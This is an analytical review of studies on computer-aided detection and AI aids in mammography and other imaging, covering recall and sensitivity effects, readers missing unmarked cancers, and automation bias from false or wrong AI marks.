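His example assumes 100 new cancers a year. Without CAD, radiologists miss 20 of the new ones and find them a year later. With CAD, they miss 10.

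| | Cancers present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 110 | 100 | 10 |

The number of misses has halved permanently, yet from the second year on the clinic finds exactly as many cancers as before. The argument is sound, so an unchanged detection rate, such as Lehman's 4.1 per 1,000, is weak evidence of whether CAD helped. The argument applies less well to Fenton's first study, in which facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average and some of the first-year rise should have been visible. But that study was too small to detect it. The margin of error for its cancer detection rate with CAD runs from about 15% below the earlier rate to 20% above it.

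Levman found a related problem in how Fenton's studies measured sensitivity. They counted a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed within a year of the mammogram. If a clinic finds 800 cancers a year and another 200 are diagnosed within a year of a negative result, its measured sensitivity is 80%. If CAD then finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have been found only at a later screen, measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. But if the 100 such cancers missed without CAD had also been counted, the earlier sensitivity would have been 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%. The measured gain is therefore less than two points, when the full gain is about nine.

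This could hide a benefit. Levman also suggests that it may help explain why the 2011 study found lower sensitivity with CAD than at facilities without it. That argument fails because, in his own example, the extra cancers still raise measured sensitivity, though by less than they should. Something else, such as differences between the facilities, would have to push it below the comparison group's. Levman's conclusion that CAD was helping doesn't follow either, because a study that could not have detected a benefit is not evidence of one.

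The journal that published the 2011 study also printed a letter about the dispute from Nishikawa, Giger and colleagues (2012), with a reply from Fenton's team in the same issue.

Nishikawa proposed that researchers check whether cancers found with CAD are smaller and less advanced, as they should be if CAD leads to earlier diagnosis. The results conflict. Fenton said that radiologists in the 2011 study found cancers at a similar stage and size with or without CAD, according to Diagnostic Imaging. His team's next study, in 2013, used Medicare records of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. With CAD, the total number of invasive cancers was no different, but the odds that an invasive cancer was at an early stage were 27% higher, HealthDay reported. This pattern fits Nishikawa's argument, although clinics that bought CAD may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

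Some overlooked cancers are diagnosed before the next screening, as interval cancers, so a radiologist who overlooks fewer cancers should also have fewer interval cancers. Lehman's team found 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but after adjustment, a reduction of more than about 13% with CAD is unlikely.

Studies did repeatedly find that radiologists using CAD detected more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct. Older CAD was good at marking calcifications, specks of calcium that are often a sign of DCIS. The Medicare study found 17% more DCIS diagnoses with CAD, according to The ASCO Post, and Lehman's team found 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without it. Whether the extra diagnoses are a benefit depends on how many of these cases would have become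 dangerous. Carl D'Orsi, a radiologist who advised R2 and held shares in it, told Diagnostic Imaging that doctors cannot tell from the images which ones will. Some of the women surely benefited from early treatment, while others had treatment for DCIS that would never have harmed them.

### Studies that read each mammogram twice

Nishikawa preferred studies like Freer and Ulissey's, in which each mammogram serves as its own comparison. He calculated that across seven large studies of this kind, CAD raised sensitivity by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%, both relative to the first reading. Positive predictive value fell only from 5.0% to 4.9%. These figures imply about 27 extra recalls for each extra cancer, far fewer than Fenton's 157.

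As Nishikawa acknowledged, radiologists who expect marks may hurry through the first reading, and the marks then seem to catch cancers that a careful radiologist would have found anyway. If the radiologist overlooks a cancer in that hurried reading and the software doesn't mark it, the study counts a miss in both readings, so the comparison doesn't show the harm. Radiologists may also try harder than usual because colleagues will see the results, which would make CAD look less useful than it is. Nobody knows which tendency was stronger.

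The answer depends largely on study design. Studies in which radiologists read each mammogram twice find gains of several percent but cannot detect some kinds of harm. Before-and-after studies measure what happens in real clinics, but they cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes, and they have trouble detecting earlier diagnosis. A 2008 meta-analysis by Taylor and Potts combined both designs and found more recalls without a significant gain in cancers detected. Nishikawa rejected the meta-analysis because it combined the two designs.

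### Did radiologists use it properly?

Defenders of CAD also complained that Fenton had studied beginners using old software. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, said that the 2007 study "was set up to fail". The data give little support to the complaint about beginners. Fenton's results barely changed when his team left out the first three months after each facility adopted CAD, and Lehman's team got the same result after dropping each radiologist's first year. Lehman's study partly addresses the complaint about old software because it used digital mammograms, although none were taken after 2009.

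A more serious gap is that Fenton's team did not know how radiologists used the marks. They knew which facilities had CAD and roughly what share of mammograms went through it, but not whether a radiologist looked at the marks before reading the mammogram, afterwards or not at all. D'Orsi had heard of colleagues who used CAD as the first reader, contrary to the approved procedure. Fenton suspected that some radiologists noticed something suspicious but decided against a recall because the software had not marked it. Nishikawa, worried about the opposite habit, told Radiology Today that radiologists who don't take the marks seriously will get little benefit from them.

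These studies therefore measure the effect of having CAD in the clinic, regardless of how radiologists use it. Fenton considered this an advantage because ordinary use is what affects patients, and he was right for anyone deciding whether to buy the software. But it limits what the studies can show about how a CAD mark affects a person's search, because they average together careful use, careless use and no use at all.

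### More recalls, but no proven loss of cancers

The best-supported finding is that CAD increased recalls. Recalls were higher with CAD in Freer and Ulissey's study, in both of Fenton's studies of screening facilities, in Nishikawa's seven studies and, relative to two human readers, in the English trial. But Gur found no change, and Lehman's radiologists recalled slightly fewer women with CAD. The increases ranged from about 5% to 30%, and the largest comes from only seven facilities.

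The evidence that CAD generally lowered sensitivity is weaker. Sensitivity rose slightly after adoption in both of Fenton's before-and-after comparisons, and in the English trial one reader with CAD did as well as two without. The evidence for a loss comes mainly from Lehman's 107 radiologists, with some support from ROC analyses that compare different groups of readers. CAD may have lowered sensitivity for some radiologists in some clinics. But the promised rise from 80 to 88 cancers detected in every 100 did not appear in ordinary American practice, although the before-and-after studies could have missed part of it.

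An average effect near zero could also hide the predicted trade-off, in which readers find more of the cancers the software marks but miss more of those it doesn't. None of these clinic studies recorded which cancers the software had marked, so their results can't show whether the trade-off occurred or the software made no difference.

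## What happens to targets that the algorithm leaves unmarked?

In most experiments that recorded which targets were marked, people missed more of the unmarked targets than they would have with no aid. This can happen in two ways. A radiologist may check only the marked places and never look at the cancer, or may notice a faint density but dismiss it because the software did not mark it. Both are omission errors, but persuading the radiologist to search more of the image would prevent only the first.

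A dismissal comes from a stricter criterion for unmarked places, whereas an incomplete search mostly lowers discrimination.

### Looking at less of the image

In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 volunteers with no medical training as they searched noisy images for a letter T among Ls. Some had an aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, and the others had no aid.

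In the first experiment, the marks showed people where a target might be. Without the marks, people found 81% of targets. With them, they found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. They also looked at less of the image when they had the marks, which suggests that they never saw some of the targets they missed.

In the second experiment, the aid helped people identify an object instead of showing them where to look. It did not improve their performance. They again looked at less of the image, but they were not significantly worse at finding unmarked targets. Looking at less does not always make people miss more targets, although with about two dozen people in each experiment, a moderate increase in misses could have gone undetected.

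Radiologists shift their gaze in a similar way, which can help them. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI aid. With the aid, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the study describes as a more efficient search. Hall (2025) reported that the area under the ROC curve was 4% higher with the aid. This is compatible with the loss that Drew and colleagues found, because spending less time on the rest of the breast can lead to a missed cancer only if there is an unmarked one there, and a good aid leaves few cancers unmarked.

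### How many targets must an aid mark to be worth having?

In Drew and colleagues' first experiment, the aid helped overall despite the loss on unmarked targets. If p is the share of targets that the aid marks, the share that people find is

0.97p + 0.56(1 − p) = 0.56 + 0.41p

At the experiment's p of 0.75, this is about 87%, six points better than the 81% that people found unaided. Out of 1,000 targets, people would find 120 more of the marked ones and about 62 fewer of the unmarked ones. The gain disappears when 0.56 + 0.41p equals 0.81, which happens at a p of about 0.61. An aid that marked half of the targets would leave people finding 76.5%, so they would do better to turn it off. (This counts only targets found, and ignores false alarms.)

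The calculation assumes that 97% and 56% stay the same as p changes, which is unlikely. People who notice that an aid misses half the targets will probably search the unmarked parts of the image more carefully, and people whose aid almost never misses may hardly search them at all. The break-even point of 61% is therefore specific to this task and these volunteers.

The calculation also assumes that people without an aid would find marked and unmarked targets equally often. But mammography software tends to miss the same cancers that people miss. If people would have overlooked most of the unmarked cancers anyway, leaving those cancers unmarked causes fewer additional misses. The marks also lead to fewer additional detections, because people would have found most of the marked cancers without them.

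### Hidden cancers in real mammograms

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports five experiments, each with 24 volunteers roughly in their twenties. The images were normal mammograms, some with a tumour pasted in, and the aid's mark was a red box. The volunteers usually answered in one or two seconds and could correct accidental responses.

In the first experiment, everyone looked for the same cancer without an aid. They missed 0.7% of the cancers when half of the images contained one and 10.2% when 2% did, which is the low-prevalence effect. The second experiment added an aid that put a box around 60% of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place for another 20%, and showed no box for the remaining 20%. It also put a box on about a quarter of the healthy images.

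The third experiment again had no aid, but the target could be any of four cancerous or four benign masses, which is closer to what radiologists face. The fourth added the red boxes to that task. The fifth repeated the common-target part of the fourth with new volunteers, to check that habits from searching for rare targets had not carried over.

| Share of cancers missed | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box | Separate group with no aid |
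|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, common | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| One known cancer, rare | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| Range of masses, common (fourth experiment) | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Range of masses, common (fifth experiment) | 2.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| Range of masses, rare | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 20.0% |

When volunteers with the aid were looking for one known cancer that rarely appeared, they missed 26% of the cancers on images with no box, compared with 10% for the group that never had an aid. They missed about 11.5% of all the cancers, so the aid gave them no overall benefit. This is close to what Drew and colleagues' figures predict for an aid that marks 60% of targets. But the two groups were different people, and the group with the aid read 5,000 images at low prevalence while the other read 1,000, so fatigue or boredom may have caused some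 of the extra misses in the group with the aid.

A box in the wrong place did less harm here than no box at all, perhaps partly because a box anywhere in the image still meant that a cancer was more likely. When cancers were rare, 6.4% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of the images without a box. The volunteers seem to have taken a box anywhere as a reason to look a little longer, since they took 0.75 seconds to clear a healthy image with a box and 0.67 seconds to clear one without.

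Kunar and colleagues conclude that people did worse with a missing or misplaced box than with no aid. With a range of masses, a box in the wrong place was worse than no box. The fourth experiment, in which masses were rare, was an exception, because volunteers with the aid missed fewer of the unboxed cancers (16.3%) than the group without it (20.0%). They were probably catching more cancers by guessing more often, since they reported a mass on 32% of the healthy images without a box, compared with 13% for the group without the aid.

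Comparisons between these groups are not very reliable. The fourth and fifth experiments used the same task when masses were common, yet the false-alarm rate on images without a box was 27% in one and 7% in the other. The comparison between marked and unmarked cancers is more reliable because the same people saw both, but it can't show how much of the difference arises because marks help people find cancers and how much because the absence of a mark makes people miss them.

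After reporting a mass, the volunteers also had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. In the fourth experiment, of the cancers they found, they correctly classified 72% of those inside a box and 74% of those on images with no box, but only 60% of those outside a box. They had seen these cancers, but Kunar and colleagues suggest that they took a box elsewhere as a sign that the mass was harmless. The gap was smaller in the fifth experiment, where they correctly classified 82% inside a box and 72% outside.

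### Seeing a cancer and letting it go

Professional readers also appear to treat a missing mark as evidence that a suspicious spot is harmless. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested this in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), using films on which the ImageChecker software had performed badly. In the 30 cancer cases, it had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty British film readers saw the cases with the marks, and 19 other readers later saw the same cases without them.

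| Share of cases recalled | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer present, marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer present, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, no marks | 6% | 12% |

On films with no marks, the readers with CAD recalled less than half as many of the cancers as the readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible even to experienced readers who knew where to look. Without those six, the readers with CAD recalled 33% and the others 54%, but only five cancers remained in that comparison. Alberdi and colleagues could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and the readers with CAD also recalled somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which missing marks cannot explain. That smaller gap may be chance, or these readers may have been more reluctant to recall to begin with.

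The recalls of healthy women help separate dismissal from incomplete search. On films with no marks, the readers with CAD recalled half as many healthy women as the readers without it, so they were stricter. They also recalled 21% of the cancers on those films, compared with 46% for the readers without CAD. If the readers without CAD had been equally strict, they would have recalled about 32% of the cancers, according to the d' formula. Strictness would then explain a little over half of the difference. A less complete search or differences between the two groups could explain the rest.

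These readers' past experience made it reasonable to rely on the absence of marks. All 20 who used CAD had taken part in an earlier trial of the same software, in which it marked most of the healthy cases as well as most of the cancers. A mark was therefore weak evidence of cancer, but a film without marks was fairly good evidence that the woman was healthy. In that trial, readers who were unsure about a healthy case tended to make better decisions with CAD. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the lack of marks reassured them.

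The software missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, up from around 30% in the earlier trial. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire about the difference. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

A newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked readers' eyes as well as their decisions. Its ten readers all worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

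The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. In cases where the AI had missed the cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and the typical fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Differences this small seem unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections, which suggests that readers looked at the cancers but dismissed them. But these figures cover the whole reading, so they cannot show whether a reader's eyes landed on the cancer. All the readers also did the session without AI first, so a general change between the two sessions could have contributed.

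Showing the AI's advice only after the radiologist has finished reading tests dismissal more directly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues did this with deliberately wrong advice. Radiologists revised their judgement towards the advice in 61 of 180 cases (34%). When the advice came first, they followed it in 36%. An incomplete search cannot easily explain a judgement that changes after the search is over. However, a wrong recommendation is more explicit than a missing mark, so missing marks may sway radiologists less.

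### Fewer cancers found, and far fewer false recalls

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied a complete Swedish reading process, with two readers and a consensus discussion. Three radiologists shared the reading of 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They read first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The AI scored each examination and marked suspicious areas.

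With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without AI and recalled 16 that they had missed without it. Individual readings changed from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only 6 times. Of the 168 positive-to-negative changes, 111 were in readings of healthy women and 57 were in readings of women with cancer.

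The radiologists became stricter, but they also became better at telling cancers from healthy cases. Their discrimination, calculated as d', rose from about 1.3 to 1.75. If they had only become stricter, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 60%. Their results moved towards those of the AI, which on its own had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%.

Of the 168 readings that became negative, 161 were of examinations that the radiologist had first rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Radiologists rarely changed a rating of 4 or 5 to a negative one. This pattern suggests that they dismissed doubtful findings, but they may also have failed to notice some cancers that they had noticed the first time, since they read the examinations afresh six weeks later instead of revising their earlier readings. They also read faster with AI, averaging 13 seconds instead of 21, so they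 may have searched less.

Because the session without AI always came first, the AI's effect cannot be separated from that of time or practice. In that session, the radiologists recalled a third of the healthy women, whereas the original screeners had recalled about 2% of them. If the radiologists had drifted back towards their normal habits, they would have recalled fewer women in the second session even without AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also do not report how many of the 39 lost cancers the AI had left unflagged, so the 39 cannot all be assumed to be omission errors.

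### Which readers lose the most?

The trial that Alberdi's readers had taken part in found no significant effect of CAD on average. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data to see whether gains for some readers had cancelled out losses for others. Fifty readers had each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without CAD.

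A statistical model estimated how the effect of CAD varied with the reader's ability and the cancer's difficulty. Readers were ranked by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and cancers by the share of readers who missed them, both measured without CAD. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers found slightly more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The share of the 15 difficult cancers found by the six best readers fell by 14.5 percentage points, from 40% without CAD.

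Missing marks are a natural explanation, because the software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones. A missing mark can cause a reader to miss a cancer only if the reader would have found it unaided. However, when Povyakalo and colleagues looked separately at the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, they found no significant effect.

The loss among the six best readers is only about 13 readings out of 90, with a margin of error from 3 to 26 percentage points. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effect changed direction, which tends to exaggerate differences. Some of the six may have ranked highest partly through luck in the unaided session, and would have done worse the next time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this, because readers who ranked higher did not generally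 have higher sensitivity. But the six had found more of the difficult cancers than the other readers in that session, so luck remains a possible explanation. To test it, researchers would need to rank readers on one set of films and measure the effect of CAD on another.

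## What happens when the algorithm marks something harmless?

Radiologists dismiss nearly all false marks, and with older CAD they had to, because the software marked most healthy women's mammograms. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, ran one system on 120 Italian screening mammograms that radiologists had originally read as negative. Within the next two years, 31 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The software made 340 marks, or 2.8 per case, and only 18 of them fell on a cancer. It marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women.

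About 95% of the marks were therefore false in a set where one woman in four had cancer. The share is higher in ordinary screening. The version of ImageChecker tested in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) made about 2.5 false marks per woman. Among 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, it would make about 2,500 false marks and correctly mark at most five cancers, so a radiologist would see roughly 500 or more false marks for each marked cancer.

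Even without CAD, radiologists would find most of the cancers it marks. If they miss one cancer in five, the software has a chance to help with only one of every five cancers it marks. Health Imaging reported that Nishikawa's team estimated that radiologists who recognise a third of the correct marks may have to read several thousand mammograms before they find CAD useful.

A radiologist who rejects a mark is therefore nearly always right. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) reports that the radiologist in Freer and Ulissey's study rejected 97.4% of the marks. Most of the other 2.6% must have been false alarms too.

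### The price of a second look

Rejecting a harmless mark takes a little time. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, timed ten radiologists on 1,832 mammograms read during weekend shifts, when few people interrupt. Each additional mark added about 4% to the reading time, so a mammogram with the average 2.8 marks took about 13% longer than one with none. The researchers had expected radiologists to ignore the marks when there were many. The marks may not have caused all of the delay, because the software marks complicated breasts more often, and these take longer to read even without marks. The study adjusted for breast density and the radiologist's final assessment, but these may not capture everything that slows a reader down.

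A second look can also change the decision. In the Italian study, 19 radiologists read the films without marks and then, one or two weeks later, with them. Sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 17% to 24%. The marks made the radiologists more willing to recall women but no better at telling which ones had cancer, since discrimination, measured by d', was 0.50 without marks and 0.51 with them.

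Even the gain in sensitivity depends on how Ciatto and colleagues scored the readings. Following the manufacturer's instructions for CAD, they assumed that marks could only add recalls, so a woman whom a radiologist recalled in the first session but not in the second still counted as recalled with CAD. Yet on the cancers the software had left unmarked, the radiologists reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without CAD and only 31 with it. If those reversals had counted, sensitivity with CAD would have been at most 34%, barely above the unaided figure. Recalls of healthy women would probably have been lower too.

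### Do readers dismiss true marks along with the false ones?

In 2006, Nishikawa reported that radiologists in a University of Chicago study had dismissed 70% of correct CAD marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. The study used 300 cases, including 66 patients with cancer. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), which probably describes the same experiment, tested whether CAD helps radiologists find cancers that others had missed at screening. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer of the correct marks.

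In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers dismissed correct marks far less often. Of the 119 women whose cancers the software had correctly marked, the eight readers recalled 97 and dismissed the marks for only 22 (18%). They had spent two months learning to dismiss false marks, using practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%. This suggests that practice at dismissing marks is not enough to make people dismiss most real cancers.

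The difference probably comes from the cancers each study used. Screening radiologists had already found 80 of Gilbert's 119 cancers on the same films without CAD, whereas Nishikawa's team chose cancers that radiologists had missed. Readers seem to dismiss a correct mark mainly when the cancer beneath it doesn't look like cancer. A mark from older CAD gave them little reason to reconsider, since the software also marked the mammograms of four in five healthy women. Long experience of false marks may make readers even more dismissive, but showing this would require varying the number of false marks, which neither study did.

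ImageChecker helped readers somewhat with this problem by drawing larger marks where its algorithm found stronger evidence of cancer. Gilbert and colleagues compared mark size with the decision to recall a patient.

| Share of women recalled | Small mark | Large mark |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, marked for calcifications | 3% of 72 | 45% of 11 |
| Healthy, marked for a mass | 5% of 275 | 10% of 197 |
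| Cancer, marked for calcifications | 79% of 14 | 68% of 19 |
| Cancer, marked for a mass | 71% of 24 | 94% of 52 |

Readers recalled more women when the marks were larger, except for cancers that showed as calcifications. They also recalled 7% of the healthy women with marks and 2% of those without. Readers might have recalled many of the same women without seeing any marks, because the software marks places that look suspicious and uses its largest marks for those that look most suspicious.

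*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared marks made by an AI with marks made by radiologists. Either the AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed the boxes and made the final decision. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, while they dismissed none of the radiologists' correct marks.

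Distrust of software can't be the whole explanation, because in six of those 13 cases the second reader did not know whether the first reader was a person or the AI. The cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, so here too the dismissed marks tended to be on hard-to-recognise cancers.

Panels in a Swedish screening trial were also less likely to recall a woman when the AI alone had flagged her than when one radiologist had. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Yet recalls that began with the AI had an 85% higher positive predictive value, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The panels may have been too sceptical of the AI, but the higher value doesn't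 prove it. A panel that recalls only the AI's most convincing cases will find cancer in a larger share of them, even if it is right to reject the rest.

### When readers accept wrong advice

Some readers accept the software's mistakes, which is called a commission error. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this in mammography, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

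With correct advice, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. With wrong advice, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by suggested categories that were too high, which can lead to needless recalls.

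These figures don't measure how often a false mark leads to a false recall. The radiologists were sorting mammograms into categories, and an answer one category off counted as an error even if the woman's care would have been the same. Every reading came with advice, so the fall from 80% to 20% combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. The mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder to classify.

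As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the advice was also wrong far more often than advice from software in clinical use would be. The radiologists' decisions did not affect any patients. Over the 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, and they had responded in the same way, they would have been right about 77% of the time. The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can badly mislead radiologists, but not how often that happens in a clinic.

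Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, came closer to testing the effect of a false mark. The AI outlined possible aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on scans of the brain's blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI made a false mark on ten of the scans. In each session, the readers had the AI for half of the scans, so practice cannot explain the results. This design let the researchers compare how the same readers judged the same harmless place with and without a mark.

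| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: correct category, correct advice | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Dratsch: correct category, wrong advice | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Kim: harmless place rated "certainly" no aneurysm, without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| Kim: the same place with a false mark | 23% | 47% | 63% |

False marks made the inexperienced readers, all trainees, much less sure that nothing was wrong. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 falsely marked places, compared with 9 of 30 without the marks. The change among moderately experienced readers could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers did not change on average. But each group had only three readers, so the results are weak evidence about experienced radiologists in general.

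The trainees still benefited from the AI, finding all of the aneurysms with it and 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but that drop could be due to chance. All three groups read faster with the AI, even though half of the scans contained false marks. Kim and colleagues had told the readers to look at the marks first, so checking the marks may have replaced some of their own searching.

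In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), people with less training also seemed to suffer more from wrong advice. Fifty-four students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, looked for fractures and other problems in images of arms and hands. They gave their own answer, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

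When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 and 14.7 points. The losses were calculated from only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, so neither figure is reliable. Rainey and colleagues also did not separate false alarms from missed fractures when they measured the effect of wrong advice.

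The losses were much smaller than the drop in Dratsch's experiment, although the AI was wrong more often. One reason is that Rainey and colleagues compared each group's answers before and after the advice, so their figures don't include the lost benefit of correct advice. Giving an answer first may also have made people less willing to change it. Many of them were right only about half the time without the AI, and many looked at the X-rays on their phones, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

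### Which false marks are easy to dismiss?

False marks do little harm when a reader can look at the marked place and quickly see that it is harmless. They do more harm when the place is ambiguous or the reader lacks the experience to tell. Sánchez similarly suggests that a mark is easier to check than a diagnosis, because a doctor can check a marked place by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis could help explain why very experienced readers followed wrong BI-RADS categories in Dratsch's experiment but resisted false marks in Kim's.

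The experiment by Sossavi and colleagues provides the best evidence that the kind of object marked affects whether readers reject a false mark. The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large calcifications, which are usually easy to recognise as harmless, 46% of those on small calcifications, and only 21% (9 of 42) of those on harmless masses. These readers accepted many more false marks than Freer and Ulissey's radiologist did. They had reason to, since more than a quarter of the AI's marks were on real cancers, but they also lacked the women's earlier mammograms, which often show that a mass has been unchanged for years.

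In Kim's study, the ten false marks were all on normal anatomy that can resemble an aneurysm, such as a loop in an artery. The same mark can therefore be easy for a specialist to dismiss and hard for a trainee. Such marks would be common in practice. With an aneurysm in 2% of patients and typical accuracy for the software, only about one marked scan in ten would contain a real one. (Kim and colleagues say one in nine, but their own figures give one in ten.)

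Radiologists may feel unable to dismiss a mark even when they are sure it is false. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk of being wrong. Another said that the doctors who order the scans become uneasy when they learn of a mark, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. The patient may then have another scan, or an invasive examination of the arteries that carries its own risks, even though the radiologist never believed there was an aneurysm.

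## Are the errors of a more accurate algorithm harder to catch?

When an aid is nearly always right, its errors become rare targets themselves, and the low-prevalence effect predicts that people will miss a larger share of them. In the earlier example, software with a sensitivity of 80% leaves a cancer in about one of every 900 unmarked mammograms. With a sensitivity of 95% and the same specificity, it would leave a cancer in about one of every 3,600, so a radiologist searching the unmarked images would encounter a cancer a quarter as often.

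Searching less may also be a reasonable response. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on checking drafts written by AI, calculates that if a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking saves time only when the error rate exceeds 4.5%. Similar reasoning applies to mammograms. A radiologist who spends a minute on each one and overlooks nothing finds a cancer every three hours or so without an aid. Finding one among unmarked images would take 15 hours with the weaker software and 60 with the better one. A screening programme may still want that search done, but a radiologist might understandably search less carefully.

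### Searching for a T with simulated marks

The most direct test of the idea is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. Online workers, paid $2 each, looked at 120 cloudy grey images, each containing ten shapes. In 60% of the images, one shape was a T with a centred crossbar. All the other shapes had an off-centre crossbar, which made them look a little like an L. Each image stayed on the screen until the worker said whether it contained a T, and workers weren't told whether they were right.

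In the first experiment, 37 people worked without an aid. They found about 74% of the targets, and their overall accuracy of 80% implies that they reported a T in about a tenth of the images that had none.

The other four experiments added an aid that drew a blue box around any T it detected. The researchers simulated this aid so they could set its error rate and ensure that the targets it missed were no harder to see than the others. The aid sometimes left a T unmarked, boxed an L in an image with no T, or boxed an L when there was a T elsewhere. People knew that the boxes would sometimes be wrong, but not how often.

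The second experiment had 208 participants. Each used an aid that was correct on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images, with the three kinds of error equally common. People's overall accuracy rose steadily with the aid's accuracy, from 87% with the worst aid to 97% with the best. As the aid improved, the share of unmarked images that contained a T fell from 42% to 4%.

| | Aid 70% correct | Aid 80% correct | Aid 90% correct |
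|---|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Unmarked images that contained a T | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| Targets found on unmarked images | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| False marks rejected | 94% | 97% | 89% |

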